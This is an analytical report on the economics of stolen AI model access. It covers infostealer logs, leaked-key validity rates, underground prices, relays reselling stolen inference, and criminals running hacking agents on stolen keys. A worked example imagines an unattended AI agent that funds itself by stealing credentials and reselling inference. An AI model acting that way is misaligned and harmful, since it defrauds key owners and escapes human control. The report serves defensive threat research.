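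An unexpired token can still fail if the user has logged out or the provider has ended the session early. Okta notes that some organisations watch for these releases and reset the affected accounts. An attacker could therefore have used at most the 164 unexpired Anthropic tokens, and some of those may have led to free accounts with little to take.

API keys were far rarer. Okta's scan found 24 that still worked, for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or one for every 245 machines. (Groq runs models on its own chips, and OpenRouter gives access to many companies' models through one account.) With so few keys, a similar batch could easily have contained 15 or 35 by chance. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), Okta's article for general readers, mentions "dozens" of valid keys, which somewhat overstates the count.

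This batch may also be worse than what paying customers get. Sellers release free logs to attract subscribers, and they or their customers may already have used the best of them. Okta has a commercial reason to stress the danger, since it sells a product that detects stolen sessions and recommends it in the study. But it published its counts by provider, so readers can leave out the Google logins.

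The Shai-Hulud attack yielded more than 100 times as many live secrets per machine, although its count includes secrets of every kind and the infostealer count includes only AI keys. The Shai-Hulud malware reached people and systems that build software, and 59% of the machines it infected were servers that build and test code automatically. Infostealers, by contrast, infect anyone who can be tricked into running them. One machine in Okta's data belonged to someone in Israel who had downloaded a doctored copy of a strategy game. Most people infected this way have no reason to keep an API key on their computer.

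### How many leaked keys still work

Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) made an early measurement of keys in public code in *How Bad Can It Git?*. They scanned new files on GitHub for nearly six months from October 2017, and also searched a snapshot covering 13% of open-source repositories. They looked only for private cryptographic keys and for API keys from 11 major platforms, and found leaks in more than 100,000 repositories and thousands of new secrets every day. Most stayed online for weeks or longer. They could find 99% of newly published files containing secrets while staying within GitHub's limits for a single user.

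GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets, publishes the best-known annual count of them. It found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The AI figure is less reliable than it looks. GitGuardian says that AI services made up 3.4% of the secrets it could match to a specific provider, or about 540,000. Much of the rest of the AI figure is probably strings that its software classed as AI-related from the surrounding code. GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI services during 2025, so some of the growth may come from better detection. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls GitGuardian's previous count "a vendor measurement, not a census" and adds that detecting a credential doesn't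 show that it was live.

Someone has to try a key to find out whether it still works. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys and tested those they found with harmless requests that only checked whether the provider accepted them. Of the 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys they found, 181 worked. Most of the others looked genuine but had already stopped working. GitGuardian has tested secrets from several other places.

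| Where the secrets were | Secrets found | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Public settings files that connect AI models to other tools | 24,008 | 8.8% |
| Machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2 | 33,185 | at least 11% |
| Private code servers left open to the internet | 57,000 | 12% |
| Packaged software (Docker images) left open to the internet | 23,000 | 15% |
| Websites, OpenAI keys only | 1,037 | 17% |
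| Websites, Amazon cloud keys only | 1,515 | 19% |

Between about one in eleven and one in five of the secrets worked. These shares are minimums because GitGuardian cannot test every type of secret. Cloud credentials worked much more often than average in its data, at 47% on the open code servers and 60% in the packaged software. But a successful test shows only that the provider accepts the key. The account behind it may have no money left or a very low cap.

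GitGuardian's most quoted figure, given in a report heading, is that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid. This is much higher than the figures in the table because it covers only secrets that GitGuardian had already confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% of those still worked when GitGuardian retested them in January 2025, and just over 64% did a year later. The calculation excludes secrets that had already stopped working in 2022, so an attacker who picks up a random leaked key doesn't have a 64% chance that it works.

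The retest shows that owners who don't replace a leaked secret soon after the leak often never do. But it's a poor guide to AI keys, because few existed in 2022. A stolen AI key also tends to produce a large bill, which gives its owner a reason to cancel it that the owner of a forgotten database password doesn't have.

Owners also remove exposed keys from public pages without cancelling them, so anyone who has already copied a key can still use it. Demir and colleagues found working credentials that had been on public pages for an average of 12 months. Two weeks after the researchers began warning the owners, half of the exposed credentials were gone from the pages, but only 26% of those they could retest had stopped working.

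### Asking prices and observed sales

Most published prices are asking prices. In 2024, the security company eSentire found infostealer logs for sale at $10 each. According to eSentire's *Hackers Are Stealing GenAI Credentials*, criminals were also advertising the usernames and passwords of about 400 AI accounts a day, and one shop, which soon closed, offered keys for GPT-4 and Claude from $15. OpenAI's models then typically cost between $5 and $30 per million tokens. A buyer who would otherwise have paid list price could recover the $15 by using 500,000 to 3 million tokens, if the key worked for that long.

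Cloud credentials cost about the same as logs. *Cloud threat report*, Nadeau's article for IBM, gives average prices of $11.74 in 2022, $10.68 in 2023 and $10.23 in 2024. Colin Connor, an IBM analyst, calls the changes insignificant, although Nadeau raises the possibility that the market has become oversaturated. More than 80% of prices were $10 in every year, and a few expensive listings moved the average. Connor also explains that nobody has checked these credentials. Criminals charge far more for access that they have checked, up to thousands of dollars for well-known targets, although buyers at that level may want the victim's data more than its computing power.

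Dark Reading's *How Attackers Invest in Cloud-Focused Cybercrime* reports earlier IBM data on what sellers charged for computing itself. The asking price for a cloud account rose by about $1 for every $15 to $30 of credit in it, and an account with $5,000 of credit cost about $250. Some sellers offered refunds for 7 to 14 days if the buyer couldn't get in. At $250, the buyer has to gain at least 5% of the computing's list price to break even. Mining Monero at the 2% return estimated earlier would bring in $100, for a loss of $150. Either buyers had better uses for the accounts or many of them didn't pay the asking price.

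Offers of AI access are even less reliable. Sophos' *AI in the Underground* describes two sellers who advertised model access, one of whom offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Both were new to the forums, but other users quickly vouched for them. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, describes the criminal AI market as volatile and full of hype, with many services that are deceptive or soon disappear. A low price in such a market may reflect the buyer's risk of getting nothing, as Herley and Florêncio argued about stolen cards.

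Data on completed sales is rare. In *Know Your Cybercriminal*, Campobasso and Allodi (2023) spent 161 days following a large Russian market for stolen user profiles, which let a buyer impersonate the victim online. They collected data on 1,193 profiles that sold, out of 11,357 on offer. They estimate that the whole market sold up to about 700 profiles a day, for up to $4,000 a day in total. If those two upper estimates correspond, the average profile sold for about $5.70, a little over half the asking price eSentire reported for a log. The profiles were not specifically for AI accounts, so this is only a rough check.

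An often repeated price of $30 for a stolen AI key appears to be a misunderstanding. It likely comes from Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025), which describes a relay that charged $30 for 30 days of access. Customers got a password for the relay and shared the keys behind it, which numbered at least 36. A headline reposted by the website CISO2CISO shortened this to "Selling Stolen AI Access for $30 per Month", which is accurate but omits the relay, so readers could easily take it to mean $30 per key. The $30 is a resale price, which the next section covers, and it doesn't show what the relay's operator paid for a key.

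### The cost of one working credential

Dividing these prices by the shares that worked gives a rough estimate of a, the cost of one working credential. No one has published what share of the credentials criminals sell still work, so the estimates for unchecked credentials use the rates for leaked ones.

| What the attacker buys | Price | Yield | Cost per working credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI key that the seller has checked | $15 | all work | $15 |
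| Unchecked cloud credential | $10 | 19% | $53 |
| Unchecked AI key | $15 | 17% | $86 |
| Unchecked AI key, at the lowest tested rate | $15 | 8.8% | $170 |
| Random logs, for Anthropic session tokens | $10 per log | 1 unexpired per 36 logs | $358 or more |
| Random logs, for AI API keys | $10 per log | 1 per 245 logs | $2,450 |

The last two rows overstate what most attackers pay. A log also contains bank, email and shopping logins, so a criminal who makes money from those gets the AI credentials as a by-product. A buyer who can see which services a log covers can also choose only the logs with AI credentials. If someone bought just the 404 logs that contained an Anthropic token, at $10 each, the 164 unexpired tokens would cost about $25 apiece. Criminals already have software that sorts logs by service.

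Attackers who collect leaked keys themselves, or use free logs like those in Okta's study, don't pay a seller. They spend only time and computing on searching and testing, which might come to a few dollars or less per working key. But the supply is limited. Demir and colleagues found only 181 working OpenAI keys on 10 million websites, and anyone else who searches the same pages will find the same keys.

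A range of $15 to $170 therefore seems reasonable for someone who buys credentials one at a time, and the figure could be close to zero for someone who gathers them in bulk. The $50 in the earlier invented example falls within this range. The true figure could still be higher, because sellers may keep the best credentials or sell the same one several times, and because most of the prices date from 2024 or earlier and demand for model access has grown since then.

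With that example's $50 in operating costs and $500 an hour in charges, a reseller who keeps a tenth of the billed value would break even after 1.3 hours with a $15 credential and after 4.4 hours with a $170 one. A miner who earns 2% of the billed value would need 6.5 and 22 hours, respectively.

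## The resale market for model access

Thieves need customers to make money from stolen model access, and relays have made selling access a business, with price lists and monthly plans. They advertise it at about 5% to 15% of list price. At those prices, the return per dollar billed would be much better than from mining. But these are asking prices, and some of the cheapest relays don't depend on theft or don't supply the model they advertise.

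### How a relay works

A relay operator collects credentials and loads them into a gateway, a program that sits between customers and the AI providers. Each customer pays the operator and gets a key that works only on that gateway. When the customer's software sends a prompt, the gateway forwards it to the provider with one of the pooled credentials, returns the answer and records the use. The provider bills the owner of the credential, and the customer never learns whose account it was.

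Google calls criminal relays "LLM Mixers", Muncaster reports, while Chinese sellers call theirs transfer stations. Operators don't need to write much software, because relays mostly run on open-source gateways that also have legitimate uses (Willison 2026, summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard). This keeps down o, the operating cost in the model, although someone still has to handle payments and complaints.

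Pooling matters because stolen credentials don't last. Someone who buys a single key loses access when its owner cancels it, whereas a relay can send the customer's next prompt through another key. Sysdig counted at least 36 keys at the relay that charged $30 a month. If each key independently had a 50% chance of failing on a given day, the chance of all 36 failing that day would be about one in 69 billion.

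That figure depends on keys failing independently. Keys will often fail together, because a provider that recognises a relay's traffic can close many accounts at once. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) mentions that Jet Night, a relay in Google's November 2026 report, has posted outage notices for its customers.

In the example, 18 keys fail each day and the operator has to replace them. At the earlier estimate of $15 to $170 per working credential, replacements would cost between $270 and about $3,100 a day. A relay with 1,000 customers who each pay $60 a month takes in $2,000 a day, which covers replacements at the low end of that range but not at the high end. Operators who can get credentials in bulk or for almost nothing therefore have an advantage.

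Herley and Florêncio found that buyers in the markets for stolen cards couldn't tell good stock from bad. Pooling also partly solves this problem for model access, because the relay's operator tests the keys and a dissatisfied customer loses at most one month's fee. Customers who would never buy an unchecked key from a stranger may be willing to try a $60 plan.

Many pools mix stolen credentials with other kinds of access. According to Willison's summary of Lenhard's investigation, some relay operators abuse free trials, pay with stolen cards, reverse their payments or pass prompts through companies' unprotected support chatbots. Unit 42 has responded to cases in which attackers added exposed credentials to a relay within minutes.

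Resold access also comes from open model servers. Over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security, an AI security company, recorded about 35,000 attack sessions on decoys that imitated exposed AI systems. It linked some of the sessions to a group of attackers it called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which looked for open servers, checked that they worked and sold access to them through a marketplace.

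Pillar reports that the sessions came from several attackers, including a separate campaign that was only surveying servers, though Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* implies that this one operation was behind them all. The article's average of 972 sessions a day also doesn't quite fit, since 35,000 sessions over 40 days is 875 a day. Because decoys only record attempts, they show that people are looking hard for open servers, but not how many real ones they found or what anybody paid for access.

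### The cases behind Google's figures

The report by Google and Mandiant is the main source on how much relays can charge to a victim. It cites charges of over $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. Duggan, who runs a small threat intelligence company, points out that Google doesn't give the number of incidents or victims or the total loss, so nobody can calculate an average.

A bill of $100,000 a day is about $4,200 an hour, more than eight times the rate in the earlier invented example. One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, ran up more than $100,000 in charges after trying to create extra keys and turn on more services in victims' accounts. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says costs can reach six digits in six minutes, but none of the passages it quotes from Google supports this. Google wrote that UNC6993's charges built up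 "quickly", and The Hacker News quotes Google as saying LLMjacking can cause large spikes "in a matter of hours".

Secondary accounts disagree about whether Google's figures of 500,000 calls in under eight hours and a bill of nearly $1 million belong to the same incident. Sugue gives them in separate paragraphs, calling one "one incident" and the other "one case", which suggests two victims. Duggan attributes both to Jet Night and a single victim, as does Antipov (2026) in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, an article on a Russian security news site. Marc David's *Why Cheap Unlimited AI Is a Red Flag* (2026) also lists the calls under Jet Night. Since Sugue never says that the victims were different, both figures probably come from one incident.

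The 500,000 calls probably didn't produce the whole bill of nearly $1 million, however, because that would be about $2 a call. Unit 42 reports that relays can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, which is around one cent a call and at most about nine. Even at nine cents, 500,000 calls would cost only $45,000. And if a victim had lost nearly $1 million in eight hours, Google would surely have given a daily figure much higher than $100,000. The eight hours were more likely a burst within an incident that lasted days or weeks.

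It's also unclear how many victims have lost nearly $1 million. Unit 42 describes charges of that size from a relay, and Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions a loss of that size at one organisation. The two reports could describe separate victims or the same one.

Okta also lists a loss of $600,000 at an AI testing organisation. This appears to be a case Duggan covered in September 2026, in which thieves used a non-profit's stolen key to run up a bill of about that much over three weeks. They spent about $1,200 an hour, less than a third of the rate in Google's $100,000 day, but the bill was six times as large because the key kept working for longer. A relay that can keep a key working can therefore run up a large bill without spending quickly.

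### Prices by the token, the prompt and the month

A relay that sells by the token has the simplest economics because its realised fraction is its price divided by the list price.

The clearest resale price comes from Poison Claude, a relay that Okta investigated in the summer of 2026. It charged 5% to 15% of Anthropic's official price per token, depending on the model. According to its website, the access came from promotional credit on Amazon accounts. Poison Claude therefore shows what people charge for cheap inference, but it isn't an example of LLMjacking, and the company that gave away the credit bears the loss.

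In July 2026, Amazon offered new customers $100 in credit and up to another $100 for completing certain activities. At 5% to 15% of list price, $100 of credit sells for $5 to $15, so the operator has to obtain each account for less than that. Relays that use stolen keys compete with this supply, so even if their keys cost nothing, they can't charge much more than Poison Claude unless they offer better models or more reliable service.

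A configuration mistake revealed that Poison Claude had 881 users, 872 of them counted as active. It is unlikely that 99% of a service's users had used it recently, so "active" may only mean that the account was still open. If all 872 had paid $60 a month, the price of Jet Night's plan, the relay would have taken in about $52,000 a month. Ecomagent, a similar service that claimed to use credit meant for startups, also had fewer than 1,000 users.

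CloseRouter, another reseller, was even cheaper. It listed the Chinese model GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, 4.7% of the official price of $1.12. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports these findings from the security company Bitsight, which followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026.

This is weak evidence about stolen access, because anyone can download and run GLM, an open-weight model. CloseRouter could have run it on its own machines or bought access from a host that charges less than the official service. The comparison also leaves out output tokens, which usually cost more. CloseRouter advertised commercial models too, at around ten cents per million tokens across its range. For a model that lists at $5 per million, that would be 2% of the list price, no better than mining.

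Other relays sell a fixed number of prompts. Okta notes that a prompt in these packages can use any number of tokens, so the realised fraction depends on what customers send. If a relay charges one cent per prompt, a short question that costs two cents at list price gives a realised fraction of 0.5. A request to review a long program might cost 25 cents at list price, which gives a fraction of 0.04. Customers with long documents get the most out of such a plan and are the most likely to buy it.

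The same problem is worse with monthly plans. Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use. Suppose it had 100 such customers, and 90 of them used $200 of inference a month each, while the other ten ran automated software that used $10,000 each. The relay would take in $6,000 and run up $118,000 in charges, for a realised fraction of about 5%. Without the ten heavy users, the fraction would be 30%. If those ten used $40,000 each, it would fall to 1.4%, which is less than mining earns.

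An operator who paid for inference would have to remove heavy users, but one who steals it might not bother because the victim pays for the extra use. Heavy use still does the relay some harm, since keys reach their limits sooner and their owners are more likely to notice. But the operator has much less reason than an honest business to stop waste, which helps explain how a $60 plan can leave a victim with such a large bill.

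The earlier estimate of 6% for a $60 plan assumed that each customer used $1,000 of inference a month, but nobody outside Jet Night knows the real amount.

### Resale compared with mining

In the TeamTNT case, mining earned about 1.9 cents per dollar of computing. A relay that sells by the token at 5% to 15% of list price takes in 5 to 15 cents per dollar, roughly three to eight times as much.

| Relay | Advertised price | Income per $1 at list price | Compared with mining | Source of access |
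|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Claude | 5–15% of list price | 5–15 cents | 2.6–7.9 times | Promotional credit |
| CloseRouter, GLM input tokens | $0.053 per million (official price $1.12) | 4.7 cents | 2.5 times | Unknown |
| Jet Night, if the average customer uses $1,000 a month | $60 a month | 6 cents | 3.2 times | Stolen keys, according to Google |

The difference matters most for short-lived credentials. In the earlier invented example, with $100 in costs and $500 an hour in charges, a relay that sells access at 15% of list price breaks even after 80 minutes and one that sells at 5% after four hours, compared with ten hours for a miner. If the owner cancels the credential after eight hours, only the relays make a profit.

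A miner can keep every machine busy all night, though, while a relay earns only when someone sends a prompt. If a stolen cloud account could support $500 an hour of either activity, a relay charging 5% of list price would have to use at least 38% of that capacity to match the miner's income, and one charging 15% would have to use at least 13%. A large relay can easily reach this level because it sends its existing customers' prompts to whichever keys are available, but a thief with one stolen account and no customers might earn more by mining.

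Relays also cost more to run than mining does. The mining figures date from 2021 and 2022, while the relay prices are from 2026. Some mining has also returned more than resale. Charles Parks's mining realised about 28% of the value of the compute he stole, nearly twice Poison Claude's highest rate, although part of that came from Ether, which can no longer be mined.

The person who steals a key may get little of this money. According to TechRadar, Google has found that some criminals break in and others run the relays. Suppose a thief sells a checked key to a relay for $15, the price eSentire saw in 2024, and the relay's customers then run up $4,000 in charges on it. The thief has made less than 0.4% of that amount, while a relay that charges 5% to 15% of list price takes in $200 to $600.

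A gap that wide shouldn't last, because other operators would offer more for keys or undercut the relay's prices until most of the profit was gone. The price of keys may have risen since 2024. The typical key may also produce far less than $4,000 before it stops working, in which case the big bills in the news are a poor guide to what a relay expects from a new key.

Google's forecast that criminals will come to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking looks reasonable on these numbers.

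### When the model isn't the one advertised

All these calculations assume that customers get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on what it calls shadow APIs. These services sell access to commercial models through the seller's own credentials, bypass regional restrictions and don't disclose where the access comes from. This definition covers most relays, whether or not they use stolen keys.

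The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two major AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of these (23%) used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other code that contacted the same services, and repeated the search until they found no new services. In total, they identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

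The tests compared eight models on each of three popular shadow APIs with the official versions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the official version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly. Supposedly the same model answered only about 37% correctly on the three shadow APIs.

A low score could mean that the seller swapped the model, but an unreliable connection could also cause errors. The researchers therefore used fingerprinting, in which they sent a model carefully chosen questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (45.83%) failed this test, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. Fingerprinting can show which model probably gave the answers, but it can't prove it. The researchers also warn against applying these results to the other 14 services.

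A 90% discount doesn't prove that a relay uses stolen keys, because a relay can also profit by secretly sending prompts to a cheaper model. Suppose an advanced model lists at $10 per million tokens, and a relay claims to sell access to it for $1. If the relay sends the prompts to a model that costs 50 cents per million tokens, it can pay full price for that model and still double its money.

It also distorts estimates of the realised fraction. If the relay uses a stolen key for the cheaper model, the victim's bill is 50 cents and the relay takes in $1, so the realised fraction is 2. An estimate based only on the price list would have been 0.1.

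Buyers get a smaller discount than the price suggests when relays substitute other models for the one advertised. If 46% of what relays sell is fake and a buyer pays 10% of list price, each dollar's worth of the real model costs about 18 cents. The same calculation applies to stolen credentials, where the price is divided by the share that work. But a buyer notices a dead key at once and may never find out that a weaker model has been answering.

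The relay market therefore has a problem similar to that of the stolen-card markets. Customers who suspect substitution will pay less, so a relay that supplies the real model finds it harder to cover its costs. Zhang and colleagues report that independent sites now test relays for substitution, which may help the better ones. Customers have little other information for judging a relay. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers finished their paper.

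Relays can also make money from what customers type. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* covers an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found relays selling access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. They kept prices low by using stolen credentials, substituting other models for Claude, and collecting prompts and answers to sell as training data. Nobody has published what this data earns. If it sells for much, relays earn more per dollar billed than their prices suggest.

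### Who buys from relays

Okta says that customers use the grey market to save money, get access they can't buy directly and gain some anonymity. Many of them are not otherwise criminals. Someone who wants help with programming may see a $60 plan and not ask where the access comes from. According to Duggan, comparable legitimate plans cost $100 to $250 a month, so such a customer saves $40 to $190, much less than the list price of their tokens would suggest.

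Other customers have no legal way to buy the models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to users in China, and China has its own restrictions on foreign AI services. Okta found that Chinese-language relays appear to be more numerous and much larger than the English-language ones that serve cybercriminals. Most of the academics whose papers used shadow APIs worked in places with restricted access, such as China. That study looked for relays in research papers, so the users it found were necessarily researchers.

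People without legal access might be willing to pay more than list price, as the first section noted. They can pay as little as 10% of it, which suggests that relays compete hard for them. Most of the benefit then goes to the customers. If a relay charges 10 cents for a dollar's worth of inference, a customer who would have paid the full dollar gains 90 cents, and the relay gains 10 cents before costs. The realised fraction of 0.1 measures only the relay's gain.

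Customers who want a model for crime benefit in the same way, without having to steal anything. Sophos describes criminals with limited resources looking for practical ways to access AI, and forum members asking one another for help with basic setup. A relay suits them because it works like an ordinary service. Nobody has measured what share of relay customers want a model for crime, but the academic users, the large Chinese market and the role-play that dominated Sysdig's 2024 sample all suggest a minority.

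Criminals also have reasons to avoid relays. A relay's operator can read every prompt and may leak or sell it. Criminals with the skill can run open-weight models on rented servers, where no AI provider checks what they ask. According to Pogorelec, forum discussion of such models rose sharply during Bitsight's study.

The choice also depends on how much inference a criminal needs. A relay charges 5% to 15% of list price, so $500 of inference costs $25 to $75. A stolen credential costs $15 to $170 and takes time to find and test, so the relay is usually easier for a job of this size. For $4,000 of inference, the relay would charge $200 to $600, and a stolen credential is cheaper if it lasts long enough.

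## Attackers and agents that run on stolen model access

An attacker who breaks into companies may not need to buy keys or pay a relay, because the companies' systems often contain keys. The attacker can use those keys to run AI agents that help break into other companies and find more keys. If each round of attacks yields enough model access to run the next, the attacker never has to pay for inference. Criminals have carried out each step of this cycle, but nobody has published figures that show whether the stolen access is enough to sustain it. The inference also seems cheap enough that many of these attackers could have paid for it.

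### When stolen access pays for the next attack

The cycle can continue if the usable value of the credentials from each round exceeds the inference spent on finding them. As a ratio:

R = (k × U) ÷ I

Here k is the number of working AI credentials the attacker finds in a round, and I is the list price of the inference the round uses. U is the value of the inference the attacker can run on one credential before it stops working. The loop sustains itself if R is above 1 and dwindles if R is below 1.

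Attacking more targets doesn't change R, because it raises k and I by the same factor. To change R, the attacker has to find keys at a larger share of targets, find more valuable keys or use less inference on each target.

The resale price doesn't matter as long as the attackers use the inference themselves, but they can't save it for later.

In an invented example, a criminal group attacks 100 companies in a month and uses $40 of inference on each, or $4,000 in total. It finds working AI keys at four of them, and each key supplies $2,000 of usable inference. The group gains $8,000 of inference, twice what it used, so R is 2. It also spends $5,500 a month on labour and servers. Reselling the spare $4,000 of inference at a tenth of list price would bring in only $400, so the group has to cover most of these costs through extortion or by selling stolen data.

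Now suppose an AI agent runs the loop with nobody in charge. It attacks 1,000 targets at $4 each, which also costs $4,000, and finds three keys worth $6,000 of inference in total. It needs $100 in cash for servers, so it resells $1,000 of inference at a tenth of list price. That leaves $5,000 for the next round, so R is $5,000 divided by $4,000, or 1.25.

| Invented example, per round | Human-run group | Unattended agent |
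|---|---|---|
| Inference spent | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Inference gained from stolen keys | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Cash costs | $5,500 | $100 |
| Main source of cash | Extortion and data sales | Reselling $1,000 of inference |
| Inference left for the next round | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| R | 2 | 1.25 |
| R if each key is good for only $500 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

If each key supplies only $500, both loops fail. The group can buy the missing $2,000 of inference and continue if extortion brings in enough to cover its cash costs, which rise from $5,500 to $7,500. The agent has no other income and starts its next round with an eighth of the inference it had before.

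Luck also matters more to the agent than to a group. If the agent finds three keys a round on average and each find is independent, about one round in twenty will produce none. An agent without reserves then has to stop, while a group can buy a key the next day.

Keys also differ greatly in value. The three-week, $600,000 theft described in the last section matches one that METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, suffered in March 2026. METR didn't have to pay for the stolen usage because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. Suppose one stolen key in 300 were worth $600,000 and the rest nothing. The average would be $2,000, as in the example, but a group that found four keys a month would wait more than six years, on average, for a valuable one. So even if R is above 1 on average, a particular attacker may not be able to keep going.

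### Criminals who attack with stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment not to publish it.

One of the affiliates, a French speaker, downloaded 1.8 million different Android apps and searched them for secrets the developers had left in the code. A second program collected GitHub credentials. Most of the breaches Anthropic has confirmed for this person began with these secrets or credentials.

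The affiliates also stole AI keys during several intrusions and used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a non-profit they had already breached. The affiliate who had searched the apps also used AI to work on a shop for stolen card details.

The search of Android apps is a weak test of the loop, because ordinary software can look for secrets in apps with little or no inference. R can therefore be very high until the limited supply of exposed keys runs out. The case of the three-week key is closer to the full loop, since the affiliates took the key in one attack and used it in later ones. Anthropic doesn't report how much inference the affiliates used or whether the later attacks produced more AI keys.

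A Russian-speaking criminal group, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020, came closest to a complete loop, in which attackers use stolen model access to steal more of it. The group tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's keys for several AI providers, and switched its attacks to run on those keys. It then attacked about 30 other AI companies in four days. AI companies are unusually good targets for this because they are likely to hold keys, and their keys often need high spending limits. Besides free computing, the group wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, which it failed to get.

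The third case involved a hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons. According to Anthropic, this person worked for a month entirely on stolen keys found in publicly available packaged software. They targeted 42 organizations, including European political parties, media outlets and think-tanks, and broke into at least 14. They took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data and published some of it. Free inference may matter more to a hacktivist than to an extortionist, because a political leak brings in no money to pay for the next attack.

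Anthropic could see what these attackers asked its models to do, so this is better evidence than most reports of stolen access. But it chose the cases because they were notable and doesn't claim they are typical, so we can't estimate from them what share of criminals who use AI do so with stolen keys.

Criminals also sell tools designed for stolen keys. Pogorelec relays Bitsight's account of one called MONST3R-AI, which its seller markets for automated penetration testing, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The buyer supplies stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, sets a budget and gives the agent a list of targets. The seller claims the tool produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight couldn't verify this, and a "finding" may be anything from a serious vulnerability to a harmless setting. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small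 share of its findings were accurate, but this is true only if the accurate ones include weaknesses that let an attacker in.

A budget setting is odd in a tool whose users don't pay for inference. It may stop one scan from using up a key that the buyer wants for several. If so, stolen inference is scarcer than the word "free" suggests. Or the seller may have copied the setting from a tool whose users pay for inference.

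Bitsight expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically to run such scanners. METR may have been the target of something similar in May 2026, when attackers using agents probed its public systems. METR was told that the attackers seemed to want money and might have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They don't appear to have obtained any private data.

### An attack tool on someone else's server

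In June 2026, Sysdig researchers watched someone use a model server that was open to the internet to run an automated hacking tool. This is Sysdig's best-known case of stolen inference in an attack tool, though it involved no stolen key and the attacks had no known victims. Clark (2026) explains in *LLMjacking evolved* that the tool sent its full instructions with every request, which let the researchers see how it worked. It could scan a target, match what it found to known weaknesses and try to break in, with the model making decisions at each stage.

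All the targets were on private networks, including practice applications that the user had apparently set up and addresses of the kind used by a hacking-training service. The user kept adding stages and rewriting old ones over about 15 hours of use on two days, as a developer would. Clark says the user's intention is unclear and the tool could have a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission was illegal.

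Clark also argues that the cost of running such tools is "collapsing toward zero" for people willing to steal computing. This case only weakly supports that claim. The tool requested seven models. Three were commercial models that this kind of server doesn't supply, and three of the four open-weight models were small enough to run on a good gaming PC. If the tool mostly used those small models, the theft saved its developer only the cost of some electricity and perhaps a graphics card.

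### What an AI-run intrusion costs

How much attackers save by stealing model access depends on how much inference an intrusion uses. No one has published bills for real intrusions, but several researchers have measured the cost of test intrusions.

At the low end, *PentestChain* (2026) tested an automated penetration-testing system that uses about 181,000 tokens per test, which would cost less than $2 even at $10 per million tokens. The system does much of the work with ordinary software and calls a model only for some steps, so it needs far fewer tokens than an agent that plans the whole attack.

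The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. On a set of separate hacking tasks, AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average attempt cost about $10, and all cost less than $60. Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 solved one hard challenge in just over ten minutes for $1.73.

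An attack on a whole network costs more. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* takes its figures from an AISI paper on a simulated company network. The best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 used 100 million tokens, took about ten hours and cost about $80. It completed 22 of the 32 steps, work that would have taken a human expert about six hours. Anthropic's more capable Mythos cost five times as much per token, so the same number of tokens would have cost about $400.

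| Test | Inference cost | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|
| Automated penetration test with few model calls | under $2 at $10 per million tokens | Mostly ordinary software |
| One hard challenge, GPT-5.5 | $1.73 | A single puzzle |
| Separate hacking tasks, up to 50 million tokens | about $10 on average | Individual skills |
| Simulated company network, Opus 4.6 | about $80 | 22 of 32 steps |
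| 100 million tokens at Mythos's price | about $400 | A calculation, not a test result |

Attackers also pay for attempts that fail. In AISI's tests in 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulated network in six of ten attempts and a harder one in three of ten. At $400 an attempt, each success would cost about $670 on the first network and $1,330 on the second. Both networks were small and had no defenders, and the model began with access to them. Intrusions into well-run companies would probably cost more, though an attacker can give up on a difficult target early.

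These figures leave out most of what a criminal spends. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of security agents, counts only charges for models and paid lookups. It excludes servers, storage and the time people spend reviewing the results. In the cost model, these excluded costs limit how much free inference can save.

### How much of the cost theft removes

Suppose an intrusion takes $80 of inference, $20 of servers and ten hours of labour to choose the target, go through the stolen data and negotiate. At $50 an hour, the labour costs $500 and the whole attack costs $600. Free inference would cut that total by 13%. If the inference cost $400 instead, the total would be $920 and free inference would cut it by 43%.

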